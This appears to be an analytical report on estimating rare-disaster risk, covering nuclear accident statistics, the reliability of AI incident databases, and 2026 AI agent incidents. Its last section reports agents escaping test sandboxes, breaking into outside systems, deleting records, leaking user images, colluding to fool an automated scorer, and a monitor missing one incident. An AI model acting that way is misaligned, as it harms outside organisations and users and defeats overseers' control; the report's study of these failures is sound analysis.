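The costs changed at a different time from the rate. The median cost of events above the threshold fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards. Wheatley and colleagues attribute this to the response to Three Mile Island, which probably included better safety and fuller reporting of small events.

They therefore fitted the tail only to the 59 events after 1980, using a Pareto distribution. The chance that an event above the threshold costs more than x is

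(x / $20 million)^(−α)

This is a generalized Pareto distribution (GPD) with ξ = 1/α. The estimated α was about 0.55, so ξ is about 1.8, far above the values near 0.1 found for rainfall. With this α, accidents that cost at least ten times a given amount are 28% as common as accidents that cost at least that amount.

The evidence is thin for the 2016 paper's conclusion that past reforms had apparently made extreme accidents more common. The costliest event before 1980, at the Rocky Flats weapons plant in Colorado, cost $8.2 billion. If the later distribution had also applied before 1980, there would still have been about a 19% chance that none of the 44 events in that period cost more than that.

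### "Dragon kings"

Sornette calls an extreme event a dragon king if it does not belong to the same distribution as smaller events. The idea is that beyond some point an accident makes itself worse, for example when one failed system disables others. *Assessing Catastrophes—Dragon‐Kings, Black, and Gray Swans—for Science‐Policy* (Ricci and Sheng, 2017) distinguishes dragon kings from black swans because dragon kings occur more often than the fitted tail implies and may give warning signs.

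The best evidence comes from radiation releases, which Wheatley and colleagues measured on a logarithmic scale with no upper limit. Most of the larger releases followed a straight-line pattern up to about 5, but four accidents (Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Fukushima and Kyshtym, a 1957 explosion in the Soviet Union) clustered between 7 and 8. A model with a separate group for the largest releases fitted better than one without it (p = 0.04).

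That test used 15 releases, and the researchers had already seen the cluster when they designed it. The standard likelihood-ratio test is also unreliable for deciding whether a second group exists. For costs, tests of the three largest events gave p-values of about 0.09 to 0.11. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) also concludes that the largest nuclear accidents are dragon kings, but reports that its tests lose power on the 20 largest costs.

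A similar analysis of terrorism reached the opposite conclusion about the largest attack. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2012) used 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007 to estimate an 11% to 35% chance of at least one attack as large as 11 September 2001, which is too high to call that attack an outlier. *Editorial* (Paddock, 2013) reports that other statisticians questioned the tail model and the assumption that attacks are independent.

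### Return periods for the next Fukushima

To allow for dragon kings, Wheatley and colleagues gave events above $1.1 billion their own, heavier tail, with α = 0.4. They estimated α from five events, with a standard error of 0.19. Combined with the higher event rate, this tail gave return periods of 15 years for an accident as costly as Three Mile Island, 40 years for Chernobyl and 75 years for Fukushima.

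They also expressed these results as a 50% chance within 10, 27 and 50 years. These numbers are smaller than the return periods because an event with a return period of N years has a 50% chance of occurring within about 0.69N years. The 2016 paper gave a 50% chance of a Fukushima within 60 to 150 years, which corresponds to a return period of about 87 to 216 years, and of a Three Mile Island within 10 to 20 years, which corresponds to about 14 to 29 years.

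In *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy* (2016), Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette put the standard error of such estimates at about 50%. The choice of model can change an estimate by more than that. The table shows return periods for an accident as costly as Fukushima, calculated from their parameters and event rates.

| Fit | Return period, years |
|---|---|
| Since 1980, one Pareto tail, rate of 0.002 to 0.003 | 120–185 |
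| Since 1980, heavier tail above $1.1 billion, same rates | 75–115 |
| Since 1980, one Pareto tail, 95% range for α, rate of 0.003 | 35–435 |
| Whole record, separate Pareto tail above $800 million, rate of 0.003 | about 390 |
| Whole record, lognormal, rate of 0.003 | about 525 |

The last two fits describe the whole record about equally well, but Wheatley and colleagues rejected them because both mix costs from before and after 1980. That is reasonable, though it discards 44 of the 103 events and makes Fukushima look several times more likely.

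The smaller accidents still add information. Counting only Fukushima, one event in 35 years, gives a 95% interval of about 6 to 1,400 years for the return period. The Pareto fit narrows this to 35 to 435 years, provided that small and large accidents follow the same curve, which a true dragon king would not.

### An average that keeps rising

When α is 1 or less, or equivalently ξ is 1 or more, the distribution has an infinite mean. The average cost of any recorded set of accidents is finite, but it does not converge as the record grows.

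With α = 0.55 and a $20 million threshold, the costliest of ten events has an even chance of exceeding $2.7 billion. That figure rises to $170 billion for 100 events and $11 trillion for 1,000. At these values, the largest event alone adds $0.27 billion, $1.7 billion and $11 billion, respectively, to the average loss per event. The average grows with more data because the largest loss grows faster than the number of events.

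Fukushima accounts for nearly 60% of the total cost of the 174 events in the catalogue, so including it raised the average from about $0.6 billion to $1.6 billion. An insurer who set premiums from the average in 2010 would have charged less than half as much as one who did so a year later.

Real losses must have some limit, but the data do not reveal it. Wheatley and colleagues instead calculated the average cost per event for three assumed limits. (The labels on the two models in their table appear to be swapped. The formula they give reproduces the values below.)

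| Largest possible accident | One Pareto tail | Heavier tail for the largest events |
|---|---|---|
| Fukushima ($166 billion) | $1.4 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Ten times Fukushima | $4.0 billion | $5.4 billion |
| 100 times Fukushima | $11 billion | $20 billion |

With about one event a year, these figures are also rough annual losses for the world's reactors. The estimate varies by a factor of eight or more depending on the assumed limit, and no accident has come near the higher limits. Wheatley and colleagues argue that losses that large are conceivable because some plants stand near cities such as New York and Zurich. Even with Fukushima as the limit, the standard deviation is about $8 billion, so we could learn little about the long-run cost from decades of ordinary years.

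### Disputed events and costs

Two of the catalogue's creators, Wheatley and Sornette, later made some of the strongest criticisms of it. In 2018, they and new colleagues published the *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database*, which they described as "of much higher quality". It has about 900 events, more than 90% of them from official sources, and was reviewed by a nuclear engineering expert. The team set aside 17 events at military sites and considered it misleading to count core damage at weapons plants and experimental reactors alongside commercial accidents. At least seven of the 15 costliest events in the 2015 catalogue happened at Sellafield, Rocky Flats or Kyshtym, which all had military origins. Those seven predate 1980, so removing them would not change the main tail fit.

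The costs are less certain. The 2015 figure for Chernobyl was $32 billion, but it was raised to $259 billion in the published list of the costliest events, in Hakner's *Risk of another Chernobyl or Fukushima type accident plausible, experts say* (2016). The website of Yabloko, a Russian political party, gives an estimate of at least $500 billion.

| Accident | 2015 catalogue | 2016 list | 2018 database |
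|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | $2.8 billion | $11 billion | $110–225 billion |
| Chernobyl | $32 billion | $259 billion | $213–356 billion |
| Fukushima | $166 billion | $166 billion | $244–415 billion |

Most of the 2018 figure for Three Mile Island is the cost of safety improvements at other plants. The researchers say one could arguably exclude this cost because the improvements were beneficial. Estimates for other accidents also changed. The third-costliest accident in the 2015 data, at Tsuruga in Japan, was listed at $15.5 billion and was one of the suspected dragon kings. The 2018 breakdown has no matching entry, so the researchers must have dropped the accident or cut its cost sharply.

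Errors of this size affect some results much more than others. Raising Chernobyl's cost eightfold lowers α only from 0.55 to about 0.54, because the estimate uses the logarithm of each cost. The return period of a $166 billion accident falls by about a tenth. But the average cost per event nearly doubles, and Fukushima's share of the total drops from 60% to about a third. Under the single Pareto tail, the return period of an accident as costly as Three Mile Island is 13 years if Three Mile Island cost $2.8 billion and 28 years if it cost $11 billion.

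### Old reactors as evidence about new ones

Some nuclear experts object to any pooled estimate, because reactors differ and operators fix the weaknesses that each accident reveals. Wheatley and colleagues reply that insurers still find stable patterns even though their clients also learn from accidents. That defence works better for frequent, moderate losses than for disasters, which are so rare that insurers have few chances to notice when a pattern has changed.

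The 2016 paper acknowledges that its forecast describes a fleet of mostly older designs and leaves out any improvements since Fukushima. Newer designs had too little operating experience to analyse. Sovacool, quoted by Hakner, responds that old reactors' risks remain as long as the reactors stay in service. His response supports using the forecast for the existing fleet, but not for a new plant.

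Near misses offer more recent evidence. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* estimates the probability that each near miss could have led to core damage, adds up these probabilities and divides by reactor-years. For US reactors, the estimated frequency of core damage fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island, to below 1 in 10,000 reactor-years. The paper defends pooling data across reactors because most share a few basic designs and because accidents repeat. In 1977, for instance, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, two years before the same kind of failure at Three Mile Island.

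This method brings back some of the weaknesses of safety assessment because its probabilities come from engineers' models. Those models missed 30% of the significant US near misses between 2000 and 2010.

The 2018 paper has a higher expected loss than the earlier ones, although its tone is much more reassuring. It multiplies a frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year by an average cost of $100 billion, giving $10 million per reactor-year, compared with about $4 million in 2015 with Fukushima as the limit. The tone is more reassuring because the paper divides the loss by the electricity produced, which gives 0.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, several times less than the estimated external costs of fossil fuels. The 2018 estimate also relies on an average cost, which was unstable in the earlier tail fit.

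Sornette and Ayoub (2022), in *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks*, calculate that new designs focused on external hazards could reduce Fukushima-scale accidents across the world's reactors to about one every 300 years. Confirming this from operating experience would take a very long time, because a century without such an accident has a 72% probability at that rate and a 43% probability if they still happen once every 120 years on average.

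## The AI Incident Database checked against mandatory crash reports

Wheatley and colleagues could divide the number of nuclear accidents by reactor-years and estimate the financial cost of each one. The main collections of AI incidents have no comparable measure of exposure, seldom give a financial cost, and contain only failures that someone noticed and wrote about. Self-driving cars in California are an exception because companies must report collisions and mileage to the state. Researchers can therefore compare a record built from press reports with a far more complete one.

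### How an event enters the databases

Human editors maintain the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public catalogue. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes how the editors decide what to include. An incident is an event in which an AI system allegedly harmed or nearly harmed people, property or the environment, and at least one published report must support it. One entry, for example, covers the near harm of Uber's self-driving cars running red lights. The editors list dangers that have not yet led to any event separately, as "issues".

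An entry can cover one victim or thousands. Dutch authorities wrongly accused many families of benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and the database lists the scandal as one incident. Its editors have proposed listing repeated failures, such as a chatbot making the same mistake with thousands of users, as "variants" of a known incident.

The number of new entries depends partly on where the editors look. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists 148 new entries for May to July 2026, compared with 109 for the previous three months. At least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo. Atherton, one of the editors, had noticed reports of AI-generated videos around an election there and worked backwards through the local news. Those 15 equal more than a third of the increase. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. Many of the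 109 earlier entries also came from Atherton's search of Balkan news sources for incidents the database had missed.

The other large collection is the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (*AIM*, 2025), run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The monitor gathers news articles automatically, and an AI system summarises and classifies them. It also includes hazards, meaning events or circumstances that could plausibly lead to harm. Of 16 consecutive entries from September 2026, eight were hazards and eight were incidents. The hazards included a bank chief executive's warning about AI and job losses, and a debate about whether AI could crash the price of Bitcoin. Two of the incidents appear to describe the same disclosure by the AI company Anthropic.

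In mid-September 2026, the OECD monitor held about 17,000 incidents and hazards. The AI Incident Database had reached number 1,697 by 19 September, but it has slightly fewer entries because some numbers are unused. The tenfold difference comes largely from what each collection counts and how it gathers reports. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) excludes the OECD monitor because the monitor is curated automatically and uses a broader definition. The paper also points out that databases of single events are likely to miss harms that build up over months or years.

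### Three factors behind one count

The number of incidents in such a database is a product:

recorded incidents = exposure × failure rate × chance of being reported

Growth in the count does not show which of the three factors changed. Atherton listed 101 new entries for August to October 2025, so the 148 for May to July 2026 were a 47% increase. The count would rise by that much if AI use grew by 47% and nothing else changed, or if use and the chance of being reported both doubled while the failure rate fell by 63%. A longer series does not solve the problem, because each new month adds one known number, the count, and three unknown ones.

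The OECD also shows incidents as a share of all AI news, and that share has declined. The share adjusts for how much journalists write about AI, but not for how much people use it.

Reporting also distorts the tail, because severe failures are more likely to reach the press. Suppose a system fails 1,000 times and ten failures are severe. If journalists cover 90% of the severe failures and 5% of the others, the database will contain 9 severe failures and about 50 minor ones. Severe failures make up 15% of the record, compared with 1% of all failures. Counting only events above a minimum loss, like the $20 million threshold for nuclear accidents, would reduce the problem, but it requires a loss figure for each event.

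### The comparison with California's collision reports

California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles on public roads to report any collision within ten days. They must also report their autonomous mileage each year, and they face penalties if they do not. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used these reports to check the AIID. It compared the AIID's monthly counts of autonomous vehicle incidents with California's collision counts from January 2019 onwards. The AIID sample contained 75 incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, based on 565 press reports.

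Abraham and colleagues' larger aim was to borrow a method from epidemiology. During the COVID-19 pandemic, health agencies had incomplete data but could still say whether an outbreak was growing, stable or declining. The researchers define six similar phases for AI incidents: no evidenced occurrence, rare occurrence, rapid expansion, endemic and unmitigated, endemic and mitigated, and rare and mitigated. A fixed rule assigns each month to a phase based on the incident count and whether it has been rising over three months. If the database were a good substitute for the state's records, most months should fall in the same phase whichever source is used.

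| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Correlation between the monthly counts | 0.123 |
| Highest correlation when one series is shifted by up to six months | 0.199, with the database two months behind |
| Months in the same phase | 15.3%, compared with 9.7% expected by chance |
| Change points in the collision reports that also appear in the database | 2 of 5 |

A change point is a month in which the typical level of a series shifts. The collision reports had change points in April 2020, February 2021, December 2021, August 2023 and November 2024. The database matched the ones in February 2021 and November 2024, and had another in October 2022 that the collision reports lacked.

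The two records differ most clearly on Cruise, the self-driving company owned by General Motors. Cruise suspended operations after one of its cars struck and dragged a pedestrian in October 2023, and its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. In the AIID, the average number of autonomous vehicle incidents was slightly higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before. The increase was not statistically significant, and Abraham and colleagues attribute it to press coverage. An analyst using only the database could have concluded that the roads had become more dangerous when a major source of collisions had disappeared.

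Abraham and colleagues say that the comparison covers 85 months, from January 2019 to February 2025, but that period has only 74. Their percentages fit 85 months, since 13 matching months out of 85 is 15.3%. They may have counted 11 months outside the database's coverage as months with no incidents. If so, removing those months would raise the agreement only to 13 out of 74, or about 18%.

The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, whereas Abraham and colleagues report at least one collision in every month, so the two sources could not match in those 46 months. In the other 39, they agreed a third of the time, compared with about a fifth expected by chance. This is still poor, but it is better than the overall agreement rate of 15.3% suggests.

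A small sample would also weaken the correlation, even if journalists chose collisions at random. The companies filed 793 collision reports, or about ten a month, while the database gained less than one incident a month. If monthly collisions averaged ten with a standard deviation of five, and the database captured a random 8% of them, the expected correlation would be about 0.4. The observed correlation is lower, at 0.123 (95% interval roughly −0.1 to 0.33), so random selection does not fully explain the mismatch.

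The two records also cover different events. The 75 incidents include some involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems, failures outside California, and a navigation app that allegedly sent drivers towards a wildfire. The comparison therefore applies to the database's whole category of autonomous vehicle incidents and does not show how well the press covers robotaxi collisions in California.

### Incidents per mile

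Mileage data should let researchers separate exposure from the failure rate. Companies reported 23.4 million autonomous miles in California from December 2020 to November 2024, and the AIID recorded 39 incidents in the same period, or 1.67 per million miles. The rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month, while the raw count stayed flat. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that fleet growth, not rising risk, explains the number of incidents.

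The decline is not statistically significant (p = 0.274). If the true rate had not changed, chance would still produce a slope at least this steep, up or down, about 27% of the time. The p-value implies a 95% interval for the monthly change of roughly −0.065 to +0.019. Over four years, that ranges from a drop larger than the average rate to a rise of about 0.9 incidents per million miles. The data therefore cannot show whether the cars became safer. Mileage also did not grow steadily. It peaked at 1.05 million miles in August 2023, shortly before Cruise's suspension.

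The rate also divides incidents from many places by miles driven only in California. Those miles come from companies' test programmes, so they may not include paid robotaxi trips, and leaving those out would make the rate look too high. Comparing rates over time also rests on the unstated assumption that a constant share of incidents is reported. If journalists lost interest in minor robotaxi incidents as the cars became familiar, recorded incidents per mile would fall even if safety had not improved.

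Abraham and colleagues note that 1.67 incidents per million miles is close to human drivers' rate of about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, but they advise caution because the database includes near misses and software faults. The state's collision reports would give a rate of about 20 per million miles, since companies must report even minor contact. The same fleet can therefore look slightly safer than human drivers or about ten times worse, depending on which record is used to count incidents.

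### A proxy for deepfakes, and the case for expert judgement

Abraham and colleagues also studied 296 deepfake incidents. Nobody has a count of deepfake use, so as a proxy for exposure they added up the "stars" that users of the code-sharing site GitHub had given eight deepfake tools, with older stars counting for less. They also adjusted for how often people searched for the word "deepfake". The adjusted series jumped in March 2022 and stayed high for 43 months, and this pattern held when they changed several of the model's settings.

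The choice of proxy still matters, because a star shows that someone liked a tool but not whether they used it to deceive anyone. From February to September 2025, the database recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, more than in any earlier period. But the adjusted risk was close to its historical average because the tools had gained so many stars. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the risk had really returned to normal or stars had just grown faster than incidents.

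The phase labels are unstable too. Under Abraham and colleagues' six-phase rule, deepfakes since March 2022 count as "endemic mitigated", but they chose the more pessimistic "endemic unmitigated" because they knew of no measure that had reduced the problem. For autonomous vehicles, raising one threshold to half a standard deviation cuts the share of months labelled "endemic unmitigated" from 30% to 10%.

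They conclude that experts, rather than formulas, should declare the phase. To show what an expert could do with the database alone, they set aside the Tesla cases and read the reports from California. They identified three turning points: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, Cruise's arrival by June 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal in October 2023. A reader can learn from the reports, but not from a monthly count, which companies were operating and where.

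This is a reasonable argument for using experts to reconstruct exposure, but weak evidence that experts can judge risk. Abraham and colleagues did not convene an independent panel, and already knew the industry's history. They also assumed that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, and therefore that changes in the number of incidents mostly reflect mileage. That assumption rules out a rising failure rate, which a safety regulator would want to detect. They acknowledge that their method found changes in deployment, not in underlying risk.

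The public wants such judgements. In early 2026, the database's blog described deepfake fraud as "a default business model". Four days later, the *Guardian* reported in a headline that a "study" had found such fraud happening on an industrial scale. The article may have led people to report more cases, which would raise the count again.

### Severity ratings without units

Estimating a tail requires knowing how severe each incident was, so even a complete list of incidents would not be enough. MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to rate the severity of incidents in the AIID from their reports. MIT says that the model's ratings agree with a consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, but that the results should be treated as indicative.

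The tracker rates each incident from 0 to 5 for ten types of harm, such as physical, financial and privacy harm. It rates each type three times, for direct, indirect and inferred harm, making 30 ratings per incident. The scale is ordinal, so a 4 is worse than a 3 but not by any stated amount.

In *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (September 2026), Giudici, Sarabia and Vei analysed these ratings for 1,498 incidents to rank types of harm without treating the ratings as amounts. For each type, they counted the incidents at each level from 1 to 5 and measured how unevenly they were spread across the levels, using versions of the Gini index, a common measure of inequality. Environmental harm had the highest concentration, at 0.461, followed by infrastructure, property, physical harm and harm to democracy. Malicious content had the lowest, at 0.359.

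A high concentration score means that incidents have similar ratings, whether those ratings are high or low. If every incident had the same rating, the formula would give 0.462, so nearly all the incidents must share one environmental rating. Giudici and colleagues' separate measure of severity shows that this rating is low. Environmental harm ranks first for concentration because almost no incident in the database involved much of it. Malicious content ranks last because its ratings are more varied, although it has the highest direct severity. Giudici and colleagues warn that concentration does not measure severity or importance, yet they also suggest that it could help identify priorities for mitigation. An agency that used the ranking this way would address environmental harm first and malicious content last.

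Ordinal ratings also cannot support a generalized Pareto distribution (GPD), which needs a measured loss such as money or deaths. Suppose that incidents rated at least 4 are a tenth as common as those rated at least 3, and that the same ratio holds at every level. If each level adds $1 million to the loss, the tail is exponential and the shape parameter ξ is 0, but if each level multiplies the loss by ten, the tail is a Pareto distribution with ξ = 1 and an infinite mean. The ratings are the same in both cases, so they cannot be used to tell which is right. A GPD fitted to the numbers 1 to 5 would also tend to have an upper limit, because the scale stops at 5.

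Severity ratings can also mislead when they measure a different kind of harm from the one being estimated. Abraham and colleagues weighted their 75 vehicle incidents using a severity field that measured the effect on national security, so a death did not necessarily raise the rating. Seventy-two incidents were rated negligible or minor, three substantial and none severe, even though the 75 included the fatal crashes of a Tesla in 2016 and an Uber test car in 2018. A count of deaths would have been cruder but more useful for a tail estimate.

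### What companies told their investors

Companies sometimes have to tell investors how much they have lost. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, checked whether AI incidents appear in the reports that US-listed companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. They started with 1,389 AIID incidents from 2019 to 2026 and could match 307 of them to 21 companies. For each matched incident, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports over the following 12 months.

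| Strongest disclosure found | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| A related lawsuit or investigation only | 3 | 1.0% |
| General language about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The general language matched both the technology and the harm involved in the incident in 84 of the 278 cases. In the other 194 it was only loosely relevant, matching one or the other.

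Chincholikar and Chawla did not find that companies had broken the law. US companies must disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important. Many incidents in the AIID would not meet that standard for a company of Alphabet's size, and Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft accounted for 238 of the 307 incidents. The search also left out press releases and earnings calls, where companies may have said more.

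To check their results, the researchers read every relevant filing for 40 of the 300 incidents with no specific disclosure, and found no missed disclosures. But a sample of 40 can't rule out misses among the other incidents. The 95% upper bound on the share missed is 7.2% (the rule of three gives 7.5%). Applied to all 300, that bound allows for about 22 missed disclosures, three times the seven specific disclosures the study had found. Even then, more than 90% of the incidents would have no specific disclosure.

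The filings provide very few losses for tail estimation. The largest were about $304 million at the property company Zillow and $478 million at General Motors for Cruise. The nuclear tail fit used 59 events with cost estimates and still left the return period of a disaster uncertain by a factor of about 12, so a handful of AI losses would give almost no information about ξ.

The losses that do appear are also a biased sample. A company reports a loss if it is large relative to its own finances, so the threshold is much higher for Alphabet than for Zillow. Another 243 incidents involved private companies, which Chincholikar and Chawla excluded, and 398 named no specific organisation. If a deepfake scam takes a pensioner's savings, no company's accounts will show the loss. The severity of an incident did not clearly affect disclosure. Companies made a specific or legal disclosure for 2 of 42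 severe incidents and 4 of 215 limited ones, but with so few cases the study had only a 23% chance of detecting a threefold difference.

### Miles without a death

Self-driving cars are the best case for estimating the rate of a severe AI failure directly because they avoid several of these problems. Miles are a natural unit of exposure, authorities record nearly every road death, and a death needs no severity scale.

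In 2016, researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. Americans had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. The rule of three gives the distance that would be needed without a single death:

3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two would raise it to about 580 million. Driving that far would show only that the cars were no worse than human drivers, with 95% confidence. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human death rate.

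The 23.4 million miles that companies reported in California up to November 2024 are less than a tenth of RAND's figure. Human drivers would cause about a quarter of a death on average over that distance. Even if the autonomous cars caused none, the upper bound on their death rate would be 12.8 per 100 million miles, almost 12 times the human rate. Companies also test cars with a safety driver ready to take over, so some of those miles may not have been driverless. If a safety driver prevents a crash, the car's failure doesn't appear in the record.

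Driving 275 million miles would take about 22 years at California's peak of 1.05 million miles a month, but just over two years for a fleet that drove ten times as many miles a month. Even 100 million miles without a death would leave an upper bound of 3 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate. A software update or a move from city streets to motorways would make the earlier miles weaker evidence.

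Crashes are common enough to measure much sooner. At the human rate of about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, cars would have about 49 crashes in 23.4 million miles, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 30%. But comparing autonomous and human-driven cars is fair only if the same kinds of crash are reported for both and they drive on similar roads.

A low crash rate does not mean a low death rate either. The two human rates imply about one death for every 190 police-reported crashes, but an autonomous car might have a different ratio. It could avoid most of the low-speed collisions that inattentive people cause and still have a rare fault that makes it fail to brake at high speed. Its crash rate would look excellent after 20 million miles, but the deaths from that fault might be too few to detect for another 200 million miles.

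## The AI agent incidents of 2026

An AI agent is a system that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps. AI companies keep transcripts of what their agents do in tests, which are a more complete record than press reports of harm. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began searching these transcripts for failures. The public count rose from one break-in in July to tens of thousands of episodes in September, largely because more people were searching and they were counting milder events.

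### From one break-in to tens of thousands of episodes

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had left an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The three incidents involved six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic's Claude Breaches Sandbox During Model Security Evaluations* (2026).

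Anthropic's search had missed some transcripts, and a fourth incident turned up in August. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. In September, Anthropic reported that the wider search had found the same four incidents and no others as severe. These four do not include an incident in July that the UK AI Security Institute reported from its own tests.

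On 26 September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes.

| Made public | Who looked | What they counted | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI | Break-ins at Hugging Face | 1 |
| 30 July | Anthropic | Unauthorised access to real systems | 3 incidents, 6 runs |
| 26 August | Researchers from METR and Redwood Research | Agents that took part in the Hugging Face attack | about 700 |
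| September | Anthropic, with a wider search | Incidents about as severe as the first three, or worse | 4 incidents, 7 runs |
| 26 September | OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers | Steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic | tens of thousands |

The September total includes both failed and successful attempts to get around restrictions, in internal tests and in real use. In some of the tests, the companies were deliberately trying to make the models misbehave. Most of the episodes are not known to have caused harm outside the company. Among the more severe incidents, Mills lists a breach of an Australian government website and 53 images from ChatGPT users that OpenAI agents leaked online.

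An episode that began in a test could still cause harm. In one of Anthropic's four incidents, a model mistook a real company for the fictional target of an exercise, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Estimating tail risk therefore requires separate records of where each episode began, whether the attempt succeeded and what harm followed. The published total is not broken down by any of these.

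### The search and the denominator

The failure rate calculated from Anthropic's figures also depends heavily on the choice of exposure. Six runs out of 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. Seven out of 481 million is about 1 in 69 million, almost 3,000 times lower, even though the two counts share six runs. The larger set consists mostly of transcripts in which the model had little chance of reaching an outside system. The best denominator would be the number of runs that actually had internet access, but the smaller set includes runs in which Anthropic only believed that access was possible.

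A search can also miss failures. Anthropic first scanned the 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The scan found all four known incidents, which is reassuring but not conclusive, because a scan that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also found that one type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the incident Anthropic considered most worrying, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated.

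No one has published a denominator for the tens of thousands of episodes. Mills reports that companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so a small percentage can produce a large total. For example, 20,000 episodes would be a rate of 4% in 500,000 runs but 0.004% in 481 million transcripts.

### The 1.5% escape rate

One rate became public in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's safety tests. According to Mills, it showed that the model tried to escape its sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what an agent can reach, in 1.5% of test runs. Anthropic stressed that these were adversarial tests, with tasks that could not be solved without escaping.

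The 1.5% is therefore a conditional probability, the chance that the model tries to escape when its task is impossible inside the sandbox. Suppose that users give the model ten million tasks and that it tries to escape only during impossible ones. If one task in 10,000 is impossible, the expected number of attempts is 15. If one in 100 is impossible, it is 1,500, and it would be 150,000 only if every task were impossible. The test does not measure the share of tasks that are impossible, which depends on what users ask for and how they set up their sandboxes.

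An attempt is also not a harm. The chance of harm from such tasks is a product:

chance of harm per task = share of tasks that are impossible × chance of an attempt × chance that the attempt succeeds × chance that a success causes harm

The 1.5% is an estimate of the second factor alone. Harm from other kinds of task would have to be added.

Even that factor changes with the test. In *Siren*, another Anthropic test, agents do routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something outside that would help them finish. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) reports that recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases. A Chinese-language news report, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), breaks down the results.

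| Test and models | What counted as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks, Opus 5.5 | Trying to escape | 1.5% |
| Siren, Claude 5.5 models and Mythos 5.2 | Reaching or trying to reach outside | 21–32% |
| Siren, the same models | Using outside resources without a reasonable basis for thinking it was allowed | 0.6–1.6% |
| Siren, the same models, with the sandbox's rules stated in the instructions | Reaching or trying to reach outside | about 2% or less |

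Surprisingly, the rate was much lower when escape was the only way to finish, possibly because Siren's sandboxes are easier to leave. The similar range in the third row does not confirm the 1.5%, because that row counts a different and more serious act.

The models in Siren ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products, which is another reason not to apply the rates to ordinary use. 杨 reports that Anthropic warned against treating the rates as real-world probabilities. The tests are more useful for comparing models or safeguards under fixed conditions. For example, telling agents what kind of sandbox they were in and instructing them to stop and report when they lacked permission cut attempts to reach outside the sandbox by 68% to 96%.

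It is unclear whether a test rate is too high or too low. When Anthropic recreated one of its incidents, two newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. If they would not have taken those actions on the real internet, the recreation overstates the danger. But the model in the original incident also described its surroundings as a simulation while it was attacking real systems.

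Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the company had broadened its tests to include impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents. This makes the tests more likely to catch a repeat of those incidents before release. Good results on those scenarios are weaker evidence about new kinds of incidents, just as a power grid's performance in the years used to design it is weaker evidence about how it will perform in other years.

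### How 700 agents joined one attack

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of the Hugging Face break-in. Two of the investigators work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, and the company did not pay them.

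OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages on a shared board. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

The share that joined depends on the group:

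| Group | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|
| All agents launched, if there were at least 20,000 | at most 3.5% |
| Agents that used the message board | about 58% |
| The 533 agents active on the board as the attack gathered pace | over 90% |

Suppose a safety analyst had earlier estimated that each agent had a 0.001 probability of joining an attack, independently of the others. Among 1,200 agents, the expected number joining would be 1.2. The chance of five or more joining would be below 1%, and it would be practically impossible for 700 to join.

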